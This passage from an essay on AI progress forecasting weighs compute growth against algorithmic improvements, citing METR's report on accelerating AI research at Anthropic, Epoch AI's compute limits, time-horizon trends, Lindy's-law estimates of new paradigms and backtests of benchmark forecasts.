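Outsiders can check very little of this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, the part that matters most for dividing credit between compute and better methods.

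The index figures, which outsiders can discuss, allow a lower estimate. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always found that the pace had about doubled. If Ord is right, compute explains some of the apparent acceleration, but outsiders can't tell how much without the redacted evidence.

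Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. METR suggests Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If it was catching up, some of its gain came from the easier kind of progress. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive by comparison.

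Public models alone give weaker evidence of a recent acceleration. thezvi concedes that, without the internal models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Across all developers, the clearest acceleration came earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived.

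It is also hard to separate the effects of methods and compute in that earlier acceleration, though it seems to favor methods. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a rate of improvement two to three times that of other models. Epoch notes that several changes came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. We can't tell from the scores alone which change mattered most.

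METR treats the twelvefold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported as very weak evidence, because the staff answered informal polls with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The index is also biased because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

### Whether better methods can sustain themselves

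A few weeks before METR published its findings, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that AI was already helping to improve itself, but too weakly to start a runaway process. He estimated that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and he saw no signs of acceleration. He also argued that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

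METR's report weakens the part of Naam's argument about acceleration, at least for Anthropic, because it includes models whose scores he could not have seen. It weakens his main argument much less. AI assistance could double the pace of research once and still be too weak to sustain further acceleration without more chips and staff. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view changed several times during the study.

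Naam's estimate of a shortfall by a factor of 5 to 10 is no more certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives 9 percent per index point where 15 would be needed, a shortfall of less than a factor of two, although the 9 is probably too high. Because these estimates of the same feedback differ so much, forecasters shouldn't rely heavily on either. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

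### The figures that companies could publish

Davidson also wants AI companies to publish data. The most useful data would cover last year's recipe and this year's recipe, each with last year's compute and with this year's compute. In his example, the company already has two of these four combinations, the models it trained in 2025 and 2026. Training a model with the new recipe and the old compute would cost about a third as much as the 2026 model. The company could use the old recipe's scaling curve to estimate how that recipe would do with the new compute, though a real training run would be better.

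If the new recipe saved the same proportion of compute at both scales, C = A × T would be a reasonable approximation, and a percentage split between compute and methods would be meaningful. If the saving grew with scale, the company could publish the gain at each scale so that forecasters would know which figure to use if compute stopped growing. A few smaller runs would show whether the gain follows a smooth curve. Companies should report results for loss and for several kinds of task, because reasoning training helps mathematics far more than factual recall.

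To explain changes in the pace of progress, companies would also need to publish yearly figures for research staff and for the compute used in training, experiments and running AI assistants. Anthropic clearly has many of these records, since METR saw its historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. A company could test the effect of AI assistance more directly by giving its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others and comparing all the teams' progress on goals set in advance.

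Anthropic objects to releasing detailed evidence because, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the size of the efficiency gain. A company could state, for example, that this year's training recipe needs 2.5 times less compute at one scale and 3.3 times less at another without describing the recipe, and an outside evaluator could check the runs. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. If that analysis includes the efficiency gain at more than one scale, outsiders will be able to estimate how much of the company's progress would continue if compute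 stopped growing.

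## How forecasters should weigh scaling trends against new methods

Until AI companies publish how much compute their newer training recipes save at each scale, forecasters have to work with rough annual rates. These rates can still give useful forecasts if forecasters say exactly what they are predicting, project compute and methods separately, and convert both into performance. They also need to allow some chance that the trend will break in either direction, and to test the whole method on past data.

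### Choosing something to forecast

"AGI by 2030" is a poor forecasting target because people can argue afterwards about whether it happened. METR's time horizon is much easier to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, often 50 percent. METR estimates it by having people and models attempt the same software tasks. This puts very different models on one scale. In METR's first estimates, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes.

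Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warns against treating the horizon as a countdown to AGI. The tasks used to measure it are tidy and self-contained, and a program scores them. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a 16-point scale, and they averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon is therefore about tidy software work that takes a person a month, and most jobs include a lot of other work.

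The forecast also has to state the reliability level. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent reliability but one hour at 80 percent.

### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In a separate study, it asked how large a training run each of the main physical limits would allow by 2030.

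| Limit | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would run short first. The run would use 5,000 times as much compute as training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training should together cut the power needed about 24-fold. The run would then need about 6 gigawatts, when all the data centres in the United States were using about 20.

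The study supports slower growth than the recent trend. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 requires growth of only about threefold a year. Fivefold annual growth would reach about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, above even the highest estimate of what the power supply would allow. A company could get more power by paying for new power stations, but it would have to plan three to five years ahead.

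Money sets a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the company uses most of the world's chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Continued fourfold growth would then require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year. Even doubling would take it from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030.

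More recent figures suggest that growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed, but that growth in the leading AI companies' spending on compute has not yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The big cloud companies are under more strain. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of five of them would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

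Borrowing can cover such a gap for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) reports that lenders committed nearly $50 billion to infrastructure for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Broadcom and Google promised to absorb part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors wanted 8.5 percent interest on the debt that Broadcom did not guarantee, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the rest. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but nobody has tested such guarantees on trillions of dollars.

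Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. Unless they then add chips faster, growth in compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

### A worked example

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Because the two rates multiply, their shares of this growth depend on their logarithms. Compute's share is ln 5/ln 15, or 59 percent.

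The table shows how the pace of progress changes if one of the rates changes. The growth rate of 2.2 is an assumption, set a little below the recent growth in new chips.

| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5 | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 3 | 10.7 | 88% |
| Compute slows sharply | 2.2 | 3 | 6.6 | 70% |
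| Methods stop improving | 5 | 1 | 5 | 59% |
| Compute slows and methods slow with it | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 49% |

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, compute's share of progress falls to about 47 percent. A sharp slowdown in compute would then leave 76 percent of the pace, while a halt in new methods would leave only 47 percent. A forecaster who accepts the higher efficiency estimates should therefore worry less about the power supply for compute and more about whether researchers will keep finding new methods.

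These percentages are rough because each input affects the other. The 70 percent figure depends on researchers finding improvements at the old rate with far fewer chips for experiments. In the last row, efficiency growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, and the pace falls to 49 percent. The 59 percent figure may be too low because some existing methods save more compute as training runs get bigger, so part of the measured efficiency gain could continue for a while after researchers stopped inventing anything.

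### From inputs to a time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If training and experimental compute grow together, the model settles into a simple relation:

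growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent, λ is the return on research compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The team estimates γ at about 0.45 and uses 0.95 for λ/β. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to the rate METR measured between 2019 and 2025. If compute grows only twofold a year, half the logarithmic rate, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold.

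They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI models reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The estimate of γ comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their horizons rose fairly steadily with compute but levelled off slightly at the top. If that levelling off is real, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion because it treats compute as the only input to research. Adding human researchers as an input changes little, since halving the growth of compute still slows the horizon's growth by about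 45 percent, instead of 50. The implied rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with a central estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37.

In the worked example, the same γ implies that the horizon would take about 22 months to rise from 16 hours to 160, roughly a month of work, if the trends in compute and methods both continue. It would take 32 months if only compute slows, 38 if methods stop improving, and 46 if compute and methods slow together.

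### Trends against the calendar

Many forecasters skip these steps and extend a line of past results plotted against release dates. A scaling law holds the recipe fixed, but a line plotted against dates reflects everything that changed in those years, including larger budgets, better chips, reasoning training and many small undisclosed improvements. Extending the line assumes that all of this will continue at the same rate, which requires somebody to find new ideas on time, even if the forecaster can't name them.

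The slope also depends heavily on where the line starts. METR (2026) gave three doubling times for the 50 percent horizon in January 2026.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 hours to 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

METR later corrected its method, which lowered the recent horizons by up to a fifth. Newer estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

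The speed-up since 2024 fits poorly with the model of Whitfill and colleagues. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, points out that horizons began to grow about twice as fast on a log scale, although companies' spending on compute did not accelerate. Progress was therefore less tied to compute than the earlier data suggested. The post attributes the change to reinforcement learning while it was still cheap to scale up, and predicts that growth will return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. One reader added that the 80 percent horizons look like a single jump followed by a return to the old slope.

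METR's current tasks can't settle this because METR considers their measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit by spring 2026. Anyone who extends the trend line to 160 hours is forecasting a result that nobody can yet measure.

A single model above the trend line is weak evidence that the trend has changed. When Mythos appeared to bring six months of progress in two months, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

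For the next year or so, a calendar trend is probably the better guide, because most of the chips, staff and half-finished ideas that will produce the results already exist. For later years, the forecaster needs the compute model, because a power shortage in 2029 would not show up in a calendar trend until results had already slowed.

### Forecasting from a requirement

Some forecasts start from an estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, rather than from a trend. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra made this estimate for the methods of the time, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Better algorithms reduce the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets raise the amount of compute that developers can afford. The forecast date is when developers can afford the required amount. Epoch AI later built an interactive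 model with the same structure but a different way of estimating the requirement. With its default settings, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal in such models. Suppose the compute required is 100,000 times what developers can afford today, and the amount they can afford triples each year. If better methods halve the requirement every 30 months, developers can afford it after 8.4 years. If methods halve it every eight months, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, that falls to 5.4 years. But an error in the estimated requirement can matter even more. If the true requirement is 10,000 times larger, developers need 9.7 years even at the faster rate.

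Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, objected to Cotra's approach in 2021, arguing that the brain's use of computation is a poor guide to what a machine that works differently would need. Cotra's model also comes close to assuming the strong version of the claim, since it treats every new idea as a reduction in the compute required. If today's methods could never reach the goal with any amount of compute, the requirement would be infinite, and the model could not represent the idea that made the goal possible.

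### Waiting for the next paradigm

If an essential idea is missing, forecasters need to estimate when it will arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander offered an estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He was answering people who say that language models can never become AGI and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. He argued that even if they are right about language models, their conclusion about timing doesn't follow.

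Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next idea of similar importance in about nine years. Under the usual form of the law, a period that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The table applies this formula to four of the landmarks on his list.

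| An idea as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander cites a 25 percent chance that an idea as big as the transformer will arrive within three years, and a 25 percent chance that one as big as deep learning will arrive within five. He is right that AGI could be near even if it needs a new paradigm. But the same rule gives a 25 percent chance that the next transformer-sized idea will take more than 27 years, so it doesn't support confidence in an early date. The estimate also depends almost entirely on how big the missing idea is, which critics and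 advocates of scale disagree about.

Lindy's law is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it contains no information about AI, and his own list of landmarks can't confirm it. The list has no entries between 1967 and 2010. In 1977, the law would have predicted the next landmark by about 1987, which was far too early, and in 2000 it would have predicted 2033, which was far too late. In any gap, the median forecast is too early during the first half and too late during the second, so someone who asks at a random moment will find that the next landmark arrives before the predicted date exactly half the time, whatever the history of the field.

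Alexander thinks the actual wait will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to it. That may be true, but more researchers will help less if most of the new ones work on improving the transformer, and the next big idea might not be the one AGI needs.

He adds that a new paradigm would spread quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the chips to do that. He expects that if scaling stops producing gains, laboratories will try the proposals they already have and find a successor within months. Reasoning training partly supports this, since OpenAI had it ready before GPT-4.5 disappointed people. But that quick switch depended on research that laboratories had started well before anyone needed it. If nobody has a promising proposal, the wait could be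 much longer, as it was after 1967.

### Adding the chance of a break

Forecasters can still start from Lindy's law, which gives an 18 percent chance of another idea as important as the transformer within two years, and raise or lower that figure. They should also estimate the chance of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the most credible causes of a break in the trend are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed progress up.

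Suppose the question is whether a model will reach a 160-hour horizon within two years of reaching 16 hours. The weights below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Case | Weight | Chance of reaching 160 hours in time |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run trend continues | 45% | 60% |
| The faster recent pace continues, or a new method arrives | 20% | 95% |
| Compute or methods slow down | 35% | 10% |

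The overall chance is about 50 percent. A forecaster who extended the recent line would have said 95 percent. The chance for the long-run trend is only 60 percent because it reaches the target after about 22 months, and a small error in the slope could push that date past the deadline.

### Testing the method on the past

The best published test of date-based and compute-based forecasts comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models with known scores on six benchmarks by release date, and repeatedly used the earlier models to predict the later ones. Some of their methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, which was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, or a single score extracted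 from several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Predicted from | Directly | Through user ratings | Through the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods and slightly worse when used directly. In a related test that covered all models instead of only frontier models, compute was the better predictor, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for date. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, so the date alone reveals little about an ordinary model. A frontier model usually combines the largest budget of its day with the newest methods, and its release date reflects both.

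The test is encouraging for calendar trends, but only over short periods. Some of the test windows lasted two months, and each contained few frontier models. Nearly all the models came from the years when companies mainly scaled pre-training, so the test included no change of paradigm.

In February 2025 the team used release dates and user ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple set of tools and for the best agents anyone would build.

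| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ by 33 points, more than three times the method's typical error in the backtest. The software around the model already made a similar difference in early 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with the team's simple tools and 62 percent with the best public ones. A forecast of "the score on SWE-bench" that doesn't specify this software could therefore look right or wrong depending on which result someone picks.

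The forecast for the best agents is also hard to judge fairly because the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026, a month after the forecast date, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that repaired every program correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84 percent, below the forecast of 87, while a model that reproduced expected answers from its training data could have scored higher. OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

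Forecasters can guard against this by using several benchmarks and saying in advance what they will do if one proves faulty. They should also give ranges that reflect their uncertainty. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the RE-Bench experts around December 2026, but their 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is of little use for planning, but it reflects how little evidence a handful of frontier models provides about when a specific achievement will happen.
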